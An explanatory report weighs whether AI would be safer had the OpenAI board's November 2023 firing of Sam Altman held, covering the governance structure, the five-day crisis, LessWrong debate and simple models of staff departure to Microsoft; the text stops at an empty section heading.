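# Would AI be safer if the OpenAI board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman had held?

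## What happened in November 2023, and which outcomes are being compared

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, the company's largest investor offered them jobs, and the board reinstated Altman within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

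People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, still disagree about whether the world would be better off if Altman's firing had held. No document can prove what would have happened, but documents can establish many of the surrounding facts, and more of them are available now than in 2023. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, sued the company, and in the spring of 2026 Altman and several of the people who had fired him testified under oath.

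### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Donations fell short of what it needed. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, as Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recounts. By the time of the dismissal, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to Al Jazeera (2026).

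The nonprofit kept control through a chain of companies, which the legal scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) trace in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company whose only role was management. That company was the general partner of the partnership in which staff and outside investors held their stakes. It also managed the operating company below the partnership, and Microsoft held a 49 percent share in that operating company. Whoever controlled the nonprofit therefore controlled everything below it, regardless of who had invested the most. The scholars infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that its own financial interest in the operating company was half or less.

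Investors accepted unusual terms, including a cap on their profits of up to one hundred times their investment, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Any licences for AGI were to benefit the nonprofit and "the rest of humanity", and the operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no duty to try. (OpenAI has since dropped the caps, and its *Our structure* describes ordinary stock for all shareholders.) Microsoft had no seat on the board. Confino (2023) wrote that week that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was backing OpenAI with billions but could not tell it what to do. However, *Understanding AI* notes that OpenAI needed more money to keep operating, which gave Microsoft leverage that was not in any contract.

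Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and that took up the risks of AI early. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a business-minded director, had left the board in March, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* suggests that his departure tilted the balance away from commercial interests. A majority required four votes, so the three independent directors needed one insider to fire Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

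The directors had wide formal powers. A majority could add or remove members, and the board alone decided when OpenAI had reached AGI and answered to no one else, as *The Economist* explained in *Non-profit motives*. Formally, the directors could even have halted the company's work on AGI, but in practice their main power was to choose the chief executive, because they depended on that person for nearly everything they knew about the business. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Altman had described the arrangement as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

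### Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever asked him to join a video call. On the call, the board told him he was fired, according to Mint's summary of a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. OpenAI (2023) announced that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, would be interim chief executive while it searched for a permanent one. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

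Over the weekend, investors including Microsoft pressed the board to reverse its decision. Murati, the interim CEO, also championed the effort to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. For a while the directors seemed willing to reinstate him. On Sunday 19 November, Altman posted a photograph of himself at the company's headquarters wearing a visitor's badge, but that night the board told staff that he would not return, according to OODA Loop. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late the same night, The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023) reported, Altman agreed to join Microsoft, where he and Brockman were to run a new research division.

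In a letter to the board on Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees called on every director to resign and to reinstate Altman. They said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees". More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of the day. The Associated Press (2023), which obtained a copy, could not independently confirm that every name belonged to an employee. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports.

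By Tuesday 21 November, when Shear had held the post for two days, the board had agreed to reinstate Altman and hand over to a new board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on. Legally, nobody had overruled the outgoing directors. Altman said in court that they had fired him, rehired him and appointed their own successors, California Insider reports.

### The board's reasons

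The board said on 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Over the next two days the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with financial, safety or security practices, and Shear wrote that it did not rest on "any specific disagreement on safety" (both quoted in Platformer). Toner said later that month that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. Under oath in 2026, she said there was no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in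 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mint reports that the memos, about 70 pages of messages and personnel documents, included a charge that Altman had misled the board about internal safety protocols. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected these accusations, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

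### Ways a lasting removal could have gone

Call the imagined case in which the board's decision stood a lasting removal, and what actually took place the failed removal. A lasting removal is not one scenario. At least four were live that week:

- OpenAI carries on under someone else. This was the board's declared plan, with Murati or Shear holding the post until a search produced a successor. Money was the obvious difficulty. ChatGPT did not make a profit, and Platformer found it "extremely difficult to imagine" how the company could now raise what it needed.
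- Altman and most of the staff move to a new Microsoft subsidiary (the Microsoft outcome, for short). Nadella testified that Microsoft had prepared to hire them if necessary, according to Wang.
- OpenAI merges with Anthropic, the rival that a group of former OpenAI researchers had started in 2021. The two sides discussed this briefly during the crisis.
- The staff scatter. Some join competitors and others found companies of their own. Capital was available for that: the investor Vinod Khosla had signalled that he would back a new venture led by Altman and Brockman, Fortune (2023) noted, before Microsoft got to them.

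Mixed outcomes are at least as plausible as the pure cases. OpenAI might have kept a few hundred people and a smaller research programme while Microsoft took the engineers who built OpenAI's products. In most of these outcomes, Altman continues building advanced AI elsewhere, which the board had no power to prevent. Anyone who says a lasting removal would have been good or bad for safety is assuming, explicitly or not, how likely each outcome was, and much of the disagreement is about those likelihoods.

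### Two comparisons that people run together

The question "Was the firing good for AI safety?" can mean two things. The first, which is the question in this report's title, is whether a lasting removal would have been better than the failed one. The second is whether the failed removal left things worse than no attempt at all. A person can believe both that OpenAI would have been in better hands without Altman and that the directors did damage by trying and failing to remove him.

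Commentary from that week shows how easy it is to confuse the two comparisons. Understanding AI predicted on 20 November that Altman would be more powerful than the week before, whether he stayed at Microsoft or came back. That compares both outcomes with no attempt to fire him, and leaves open which of the two was preferable. Platformer complained the same day that the affair had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks", which also compares the aftermath with the week before.

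The comparisons do connect, and some simple algebra shows how. Write L for how safe things would be after a lasting removal, F for the failed one and N for no attempt. Then

L − F = (L − N) + (N − F).

The advantage of a lasting removal over what happened is any good the change of leader would have done, plus any harm the failed attempt did. A reader who thinks a new chief executive would have changed nothing (L = N) should still prefer a lasting removal if the failed attempt did harm, because a successful one would have avoided that harm. This makes the title question easier to answer "yes" than it first looks, but a reader can learn little about Altman from a "yes" reached this way.

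Whether the directors were right to try is a separate question that depends on their odds of success. If L is better than N and N is better than F, an attempt with probability p of succeeding is worth making only if p is greater than (N − F) / (L − F). For example, if success would have added three units of safety and failure would have removed one, the attempt needed a better than one-in-four chance. Nobody can put real numbers on these outcomes, but two people can agree about Altman and still disagree about the board because they differ on how likely it was to succeed.

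"No attempt" is also a less stable outcome than it sounds, because a board majority willing to act against Altman might not have lasted into 2024. He and Toner had already clashed that autumn over a report she co-wrote, which criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT's release.

### What "safer" could mean

People use "safer" to mean at least four things. The first is more care at OpenAI, with longer testing before a release, more computing power for safety research, and leaders willing to hold a product back. The second is slower progress across the field, which would give researchers and governments time. The third is weaker race dynamics, meaning less of the pressure on developers to move faster and take less care because rivals may get ahead. Toner's report had described this pressure, with competitors reacting to ChatGPT by speeding up or circumventing their internal safety and ethics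 reviews, as Aprill and colleagues summarise it. The fourth is better outside oversight, whether from regulators or from directors with no money at stake. OpenAI's board was an experiment in this kind of oversight, since it gave the formal power to replace the company's leaders to people charged with preventing harm rather than to investors.

A lasting removal could easily have improved one of these outcomes while worsening another. Understanding AI argued that a more careful OpenAI that sold its products less aggressively could not have paid for hundreds of leading researchers or for training new models. On this argument, its caution would soon have had little effect, as power passed to firms that might care less about safety than OpenAI had under Altman. If the staff had scattered, they would have lost months of work, slowing progress, but might then have founded several new competitors,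 intensifying the race. A merger with Anthropic would have removed a rival but put more of the technology under a single management.

Oversight could have improved even if the other outcomes had not. If the dismissal had held, it would have shown that a nonprofit board could remove the head of a leading AI company over its investors' objections, and that precedent might have been valuable even if OpenAI had shrunk afterwards. In a podcast interview that Musk's lawyers raised at the trial, Altman conceded that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own. Toner's statement is a reason not to assume that the board wanted slower progress. Directors who remove a chief executive because they cannot trust what he tells them may well want a successor who builds at the same speed and reports honestly.

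## The main answers and where they part

In the week of the firing, people who worry about AI risk disagreed about whether the board had helped their cause. Some thought AI would be safer if Altman stayed out. Others expected that outcome to do harm, because the same researchers would continue their work at Microsoft with more money and fewer restraints. Some thought the real damage came from the failed attempt to remove him, and a few doubted that it mattered much who ran OpenAI.

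All four views appear in one thread on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI safety write. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and posts as johnswentworth, published *Dialogue on the Claim* (2023) there on Tuesday 21 November, hours before the board settled with Altman. In it, he and Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, debate whether the firing and its immediate aftermath had reduced existential risk from AGI, the risk that AGI destroys humanity or its future. The post drew 84 comments, and several of them state a position better than the professional commentators did.

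### A lasting removal would have helped

One commenter on the *Dialogue on the Claim* expected a change of leader to help, for three reasons. Altman himself added to the pressure to race. Any upheaval at the top slows an organisation down, perhaps by months, judging by reorganisations the commenter had been through. And a dismissal that held would "set a precedent for reorienting a profit corp for safety reasons".

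A delay of months would help little unless researchers or governments used it. The precedent set by the firing could have lasted longer. Ann Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued for that precedent in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023). She reasoned that a nonprofit's directors must see that it meets its mission, so they have cause to act when they believe the chief executive is failing that mission. If OpenAI's mission implied caution, then caution was a worthy goal, even though investors might not like the pitch. She also criticized the board, saying Toner should have resigned before publishing a paper critical of the company, and she conceded that OpenAI could neither research nor deploy anything if most of its staff quit or its money ran out. Her argument from duty can therefore show that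 the directors were entitled to act, but not that the result would have been safer.

Toner made a bolder argument during the crisis. When an OpenAI lawyer warned the directors that the company might not survive Altman's firing, she answered, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Her answer startled some of the executives present. The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange in a December 2023 interview with her, which Kanebridge News reprinted as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

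Toner said she was answering a threat, though taken alone the line sounds like a wish to see OpenAI fail. By her account, the lawyer claimed that the directors had to resign immediately because they would breach their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of board members, if the company fell apart. She took this as an "intimidation tactic". Her point was that OpenAI's continued existence is not, by definition, necessary to the nonprofit's mission.

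The argument is that OpenAI's mission describes an outcome for humanity, and the company is one means to it. OpenAI wrote this into its charter, which says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a phrase that the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup* highlights. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. So OpenAI had already said publicly that it should give way in some circumstances. In practice, too, directors who can never accept the loss of the company can never fire a chief executive whose staff will follow him out, whatever he has done.

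"Consistent with the mission" is still a much weaker claim than "good for the mission". Toner told the Journal that the directors had "all worked very hard to ensure the company could continue succeeding". When a social media thread accused her of contradicting herself, Gary Marcus defended her in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* by distinguishing what the board preferred from what the mission allowed. Whether OpenAI's collapse would have served the mission depends on who would have taken over its work. Under the charter, OpenAI would stand aside for a careful rival, but in November 2023 Microsoft was the most likely successor.

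### A lasting removal would have done harm

Most of OpenAI's restraints, including the nonprofit board, the charter and the cap on profits, belonged to the institution and would not follow an engineer to a new employer. A commenter under the *Dialogue* predicted that if staff moved to Microsoft, the company would go from a 49 percent stake to full control. The researchers keenest on speed, "diluted and restrained" at OpenAI, would work together under an owner that encouraged them. They would not be starting from scratch, since much of the most capable staff and leadership would come too. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up that July to find ways to keep AI far more capable than people under human direction, would slow down badly, or vanish if OpenAI did.

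Another commenter worried that breaking up OpenAI would spread its technical insights to more groups, possibly less scrupulous ones, and lose a lead that OpenAI might otherwise have used to work on safety. The commenter argued that any company with enough cash could buy computing power, so what held the others back was a lack of insight. OpenAI had the best model, GPT-4, and so presumably the most insight. Someone objected that GPT-4 was also trained with the most computing power, which suggests that computing power was what mattered. The reply was that Falcon-180B was trained with roughly as much computation as Anthropic's Claude 2 and was nowhere near as good. The exchange didn't settle the matter, but the case for harm only requires the claim about insight to be partly true.

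Some of Altman's defenders went further and valued him as a voice for safety. Joshua Achiam (2023), who worked at OpenAI, wrote on 24 November that safety is a negotiation among everyone the technology affects, and that people can take part only if they know it is happening. He wrote that Altman had "fully activated and engaged the public" in this discussion and had spoken candidly about the dangers, "neither over- nor under-playing the risks, including existential risks". Achiam was defending his own chief executive three days after the reinstatement, so his praise should carry somewhat less weight. His evidence is also about what Altman told the public, but the directors' complaint was about what Altman told the board.

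Murati's claim that OpenAI would have collapsed adds to this case, which is a serious one because the nonprofit board would have kept its authority over a company with no staff. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, made one of the loudest objections to the firing, writing that the directors' effective altruism "could have set back the world's path to the tremendous benefits" of AI. But his objection doesn't support this case, because it is about delay, which someone who wants a slower race would count in the board's favour.

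### Wentworth and Ruby on the Microsoft outcome

Wentworth and Ruby debated before anyone knew Altman would be reinstated, so they compared his expected move to Microsoft with a world in which the board had not fired him.

Wentworth could not see why people around him were unhappy. In his view, the leaders "most focused on racing to AGI and least focused on safety" were leaving OpenAI, and many like-minded employees would go with them. He expected them to get far less done in the corporate bureaucracy they were joining, the kind of place where dynamic founders and researchers "go to die". If OpenAI survived, he thought it would push the frontier less and work on safety more. If it shut down, the main effect would be that many people who wanted to race ended up sidelined at Microsoft, "which is great". He faulted the directors for not publishing their reasons, but thought the mistake would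 matter little in the long run.

Ruby immediately identified productivity at Microsoft as the crux. Altman might be competent enough to get past the bureaucracy, and might even end up running much of Microsoft. He would have more resources and fewer restrictions there than at OpenAI, and he wouldn't have to raise money. Microsoft needed him and knew he could leave again with his followers, so it would be unlikely to slow him down with procedure. Nadella had already pointed to LinkedIn and GitHub as companies Microsoft owned and largely left alone.

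Wentworth found the LinkedIn example funny because he thought the product had peaked just before Microsoft bought it. Ruby conceded this and offered Instagram and Pixar instead as acquisitions that had kept their freedom. Wentworth accepted Pixar, called Instagram debatable, and noted that Microsoft had bought neither. He also doubted that Altman knew how to work inside a large bureaucracy and, with low confidence, that he had run much of OpenAI day to day. He said that people who want to accelerate AGI have to end up somewhere, and that the only place he could think of that might be better than Microsoft was a defence contractor, which would have at least as much bloat and would keep all the work secret.

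Ruby had the better of the argument on productivity, and two comments bear on it more directly than anything the debaters had. An employee on the GitHub team that makes its coding assistant reported that, years after the acquisition, GitHub still used Google's office software and Slack, had much less bureaucracy than Microsoft, and at worst had to "jump through some hoops" for computing power. The employee expected an OpenAI group to get the same treatment. Another reader argued that Altman surely knew whatever Wentworth knew about Microsoft and had still accepted its offer, when he could easily have raised money for his own company, so Wentworth could be right only if Altman had made a big mistake. Somebody replied that Altman might care more about his own position than about building AGI, in which case the move could suit him and still cripple the work.

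They disagreed more sharply about race dynamics. Wentworth's median expectation was that the developer arguably in the lead had just dropped out: "Timelines just got that much longer, race dynamics just got much weaker." He called this one of the best things that corporate governance could realistically deliver. Ruby thought the idea that the race had weakened was "crazy". In Ruby's view, OpenAI had raced hard but had included people who urged restraint, such as Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together. Ruby expected Microsoft to be less cautious, focus more on profit, and have enough money to make its own chips. Google would feel more threatened, and two giants would be racing with billions each. Wentworth replied that it makes no difference how hard a laggard believes it is racing. He considered Facebook out of the running and expected the same of Microsoft within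 a year.

A commenter pointed out that laggards still matter because they limit how long the leaders can pause. If Facebook is one or two years behind and takes no care, a careful leader has at most a year or two to spend on safety before Facebook catches up. A Microsoft group that fell behind the new leaders, but by less than Facebook, would shorten that time. For Wentworth's argument to hold, the group had to fall far behind, not just lose the lead.

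They also disagreed about how much the firing had hurt the credibility of people concerned about AI risk. Ruby feared that the directors had made this group look untrustworthy or inept, and that this could do more damage than its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder who had funded effective altruist causes. Wentworth thought the Bankman-Fried episode had turned out not that bad after a year, and that people always overrate a loss of status for their own group. He asked for a story, with made-up details, showing how the damage could happen. In Ruby's story, Wentworth's circle makes a discovery that matters for alignment, but Leike feels burned, Sutskever cannot push the idea among colleagues who resent the "doomers", and officials in Washington and London fear being associated with the group. If the safer method also costs more, nobody adopts it. Wentworth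 then asked how much more likely the weekend's events had made such an outcome, and Ruby declined to give a number.

In a poll on the claim, 31 people disagreed with Wentworth and three others agreed. Thirty-six hours later, when Altman was back at OpenAI, a comment at the end of the debate read, "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." That is a fair criticism of Wentworth's forecast, which assumed that the move to Microsoft would happen. One commenter had already complained that the debate ignored the possibility that Altman would be reinstated, which a prediction market then put at 75 percent. But Wentworth's conditional claim, that the group would wither if it moved to Microsoft, was never tested.

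### The attempt was the mistake

After Altman returned, attention shifted from the effects of removing him to the harm done by the failed attempt. A commenter under the *Dialogue* proposed a simple model in which the directors' real power equalled their formal power multiplied by Altman's estimate of the chance that they could use it successfully. In this model, Altman had reason to avoid provoking the board while he was unsure he would win, and lost that reason once he had won. On this view, a weak board that never acts is more useful than the same board after a defeat.

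Others in the thread replied that the defeat had only exposed a board without power, and one was glad to see the "fig leaf" removed. The directors lost little if they had no real power, but if they had some, however fragile, they lost it for nothing. Another commenter warned against confusing what the weekend had changed with what it had revealed, since much of the gloom concerned facts about Altman and OpenAI that had been true a week earlier.

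Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, traced the mistake to well before November. In a 2 December comment on Salter's (2023) thread, *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, he wrote that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman. They had lent him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, mostly refrained from criticising him, and then launched a surprise attack. Earlier and more open criticism might have made the attack unnecessary, or at least less of a shock to the staff.

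One participant in the LessWrong thread opposed the firing because it looked dishonourable, whatever its consequences. The participant argued that the directors could have shown Altman five documented deceptions, given him three months' notice and shown the list to any employee who asked. Critics answered that three months would have given him time to organise against them, which seems right, since he regained his job in five days. The complaint about the staff is harder to dismiss, because the directors had Sutskever's memos and shared none of that evidence with the employees whose support they needed.

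Not everyone saw the settlement as a defeat for safety, and Shear welcomed it. The commenter who had listed three reasons for removing Altman turned mildly against the removal, citing bad publicity and the likelihood that AI would now become a tribal issue sooner. That is consistent with the commenter's other view, that the way Altman had won strengthened the original case for removing him.

### It would have changed little

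Sceptics argue that investors would have kept funding AI development even if the firing had held. One wrote that the global market "wants" AGI, and that the investors who had been ready to give OpenAI tens of billions "still have their money" and would put it somewhere. If Microsoft's bureaucracy stifled Altman's group, a start-up would hire the former OpenAI staff and investors would fund it. After a brief delay, the field's new leader might have no safety culture beyond the legal minimum. If Microsoft instead funded the group generously, capabilities would grow as before.

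The same commenter argued that the business could sustain itself, calculating a 13 percent return from revenue of $1.3 billion a year, an assumed profit margin of 10 percent and costs of about $1 billion. When asked whether OpenAI made money on each additional user, the commenter conceded that it probably lost some. The calculation proves little because the margin was a guess, but the argument depends only on investors expecting profits later.

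A better objection is that the market does not always replace a lost developer. Another participant argued that the leading laboratories existed because their founders believed in AGI. Ordinary companies, on this view, would sell chatbots and make them larger without knowing what to research next, and Facebook's commercially run laboratory was behind. If that was right in 2023, losing one committed developer could have mattered for years.

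Staff incentives push in the same direction as capital. Skeet noted that Altman had been arranging a sale that would let employees cash out shares, and she suspected that they were more interested in profit than the board was. Any successor would have inherited those employees. Toner and McCauley themselves came to doubt how much a board can do, arguing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports. Their argument doesn't imply that their decision made no difference. Even if capital and rivals determine roughly when a technology arrives, its makers may still have some choice about how carefully they test it.

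### A break-even example

A little arithmetic shows how people who agree on the odds can disagree about the removal. Let g be the gain in safety if OpenAI survives under new leadership, h the harm if the staff move to Microsoft, and p the chance that they move. Both g and h are measured against a world in which the board never acted, and for simplicity these are the only two outcomes. The expected effect of a lasting removal is

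(1 − p)g − ph,

which is positive when p is below g/(g + h).

All the numbers here are invented. With g = 1 and h = 2, the removal helps only if the chance of a move is below one third. With g = 2 and h = 1, it helps only if the chance is below two thirds. So if two people both put the chance at one half but differ on g and h in this way, one expects a loss of 0.5 and the other a gain of 0.5.

Wentworth has no break-even point because he thinks the move itself helps, which makes h negative. If h = −1 and g = 2, the expected effect is 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, which is positive whatever the value of p. Only news about Microsoft, not news about how many employees would really have left, could change his mind about whether the effect is positive. Conversely, someone who expects harm from the move and no gain from a new leader will oppose the removal whatever the value of p.

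The sceptics think g and h are both tiny. The threshold depends only on their ratio, so it can still fall anywhere, but in their view the firing would have made little difference to safety whichever side of the threshold the truth lies on.

Compared with what actually happened, a lasting removal would also have avoided the harm of the failed attempt, f, which raises the threshold to (g + f)/(g + h). With g = 1, h = 2 and f = 1, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds.

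### The facts in dispute

Behind these letters lie questions about people and companies, on some of which there is now evidence:

- Would the staff have carried out their threat, and how many of them? This fixes p.
- What safeguards would they have worked under at Microsoft, and would they have worked faster or slower? This fixes the size of h, and whether it counts as harm at all.
- What would Murati, Shear, a permanent successor or Anthropic's managers have done with OpenAI? Without an answer g is a guess.
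- Did the failed removal strengthen Altman's control, drive out safety staff or discredit safety-minded governance? These are the components of f.
- How quickly would investors and rivals have filled the gap that a weakened OpenAI left? The faster they would have done so, the smaller both g and h become.

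## Whether OpenAI's staff would have left for Microsoft

The 747 people who signed the staff letter made up 97 percent of OpenAI's employees, but very few people had resigned. Only a handful of researchers had followed Brockman out on the Friday night, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 court exhibits from Musk's lawsuit. The signatories wrote only that they "may" quit, as *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported that day. Signing a conditional threat is much easier than giving up a job, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people would have left.

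Leaving OpenAI and joining Microsoft were also separate decisions. An employee who dreaded working at Microsoft could still see no future at a company whose founders, investors and engineers were all leaving.

### Microsoft's offer

On Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. That evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, which GeekWire found among the exhibits. Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then put money into the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", to which Altman replied "kk".

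Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that hiring Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff could have cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reports. The money would have matched their pay and replaced the OpenAI shares they stood to lose. The American Bazaar attributes the estimate to Microsoft, while Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes it to one of OpenAI's co-founders. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* gives the most specific account, describing a text exchange between Altman, Nadella and Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Lightcap wrote that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the shares Sutskever had already earned. The figure may therefore have begun as OpenAI executives' estimate of what their colleagues were owed, rather than a sum Microsoft had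 agreed to pay.

$25 billion was a lot of money even for Microsoft, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI up to then. Divided equally among 770 people, it comes to about $32 million each, although founders and early employees would have received much of it.

Still, Microsoft had strong reasons to pay. Nadella testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI for its core technology, GeekWire reported. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the expected return on its OpenAI investment at $92 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). That return would have been at risk if the people who built the models had gone to a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He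 wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's company xAI.

On Monday, employees had only a verbal promise that their compensation would be matched. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports this, drawing on Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff. One employee doubted that Microsoft would ever pay for the lost equity. The subsidiary was real and employees had a strong motive to leave, but nobody had yet seen terms they could sign.

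### Why each signature made the next one easier

A small model shows how an outside offer can turn a grievance into a mass departure. Let V be what an employee's future at OpenAI is worth if everybody stays, and let s be the share of colleagues the employee expects to leave. Suppose that the value of staying falls in proportion to s, because a company that loses its engineers will soon lose customers and investors too. Staying is then worth V(1 − s). If a job elsewhere is worth W, the employee leaves when

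W > V(1 − s), which is the same as s > 1 − W/V.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an employee's best outside job is worth 40 percent of V. The employee then leaves only if they expect more than 60 percent of their colleagues to leave. If a new offer raises the value of the outside job to 90 percent of V, that threshold drops to 10 percent.

Microsoft's offer raised W for everyone at once. It also removed a common obstacle to leaving as a group, since few employers can hire several hundred people together. Signatures raised s, or at least everybody's estimate of it. Signing also became safer as more people did it. Someone who signs alone may lose their job, but a board cannot fire 500 people without destroying the company, and by then it is more awkward not to have signed. On Monday the reported count rose from more than 500, in a news report that AIPressRoom reposted, to nearly 600 in *Sam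 Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023), and then past 700.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. GeekWire places these messages around the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In her view it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back, as Luciano-Adams reports. The directors' main power was to choose who ran OpenAI, and that power would matter little if the staff left.

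Employees who signed the letter as a bluff could have set off real departures about as easily as those who meant it, because employees could see one another's names but not their reasons for signing. Had the board refused to give way, people who had signed only to bring Altman back would have seen more than 700 other names and wondered whether the company would last until Christmas. Some of them would then have actually had to leave.

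### The share sale

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was in the final stages of leading a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That was roughly three times its valuation in April, according to HRKatha. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal might close within weeks. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price, according to a report from The Information quoted by The Loadstar. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on track once Altman returned, with investors ready to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more.

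Employees who signed the letter could want Altman back without admiring him. One told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million over four years, according to Sohail. Other employees described the move to Microsoft as a bluff. A current employee said no one wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the major companies. Some said they had felt pressured to sign. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) presents the same interviews as a confession.

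The interviews are good evidence that some signatories were bargaining and that some did not sign freely, but they can't show how many. They covered several people out of 770, all anonymous, who spoke after the threat to leave had worked, when they had nothing to lose by calling it a bluff.

While Altman might return, the share sale gave employees a reason to sign the letter and stay put. If he had stayed out and the buyers had withdrawn, employees would have lost their best financial reason to remain at OpenAI, and those who had signed for the money could have left for the same reason in December. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written when the move looked settled, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to replace the lost equity with its own stock, in packages of more than $10 million for employees who had been at OpenAI for several years. This was speculation, but it fits the sums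 that Lightcap and Nadella were discussing.

*OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) reported that some signatories were on work visas they could lose if they quit. They risked more than their colleagues by threatening to quit, which suggests that they meant it. The risk also gave them a strong reason to wait for a firm job offer before resigning.

OpenAI's staff would have had offers besides Microsoft's. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was also trying to recruit them. Reluctance to join Microsoft therefore makes it less likely that they would have gone there, but not much more likely that they would have stayed at OpenAI. Nadella said in a deposition quoted by GeekWire that "the worst outcome" for him was that everyone would leave and go to Microsoft's competitors.

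### What the witnesses had at stake

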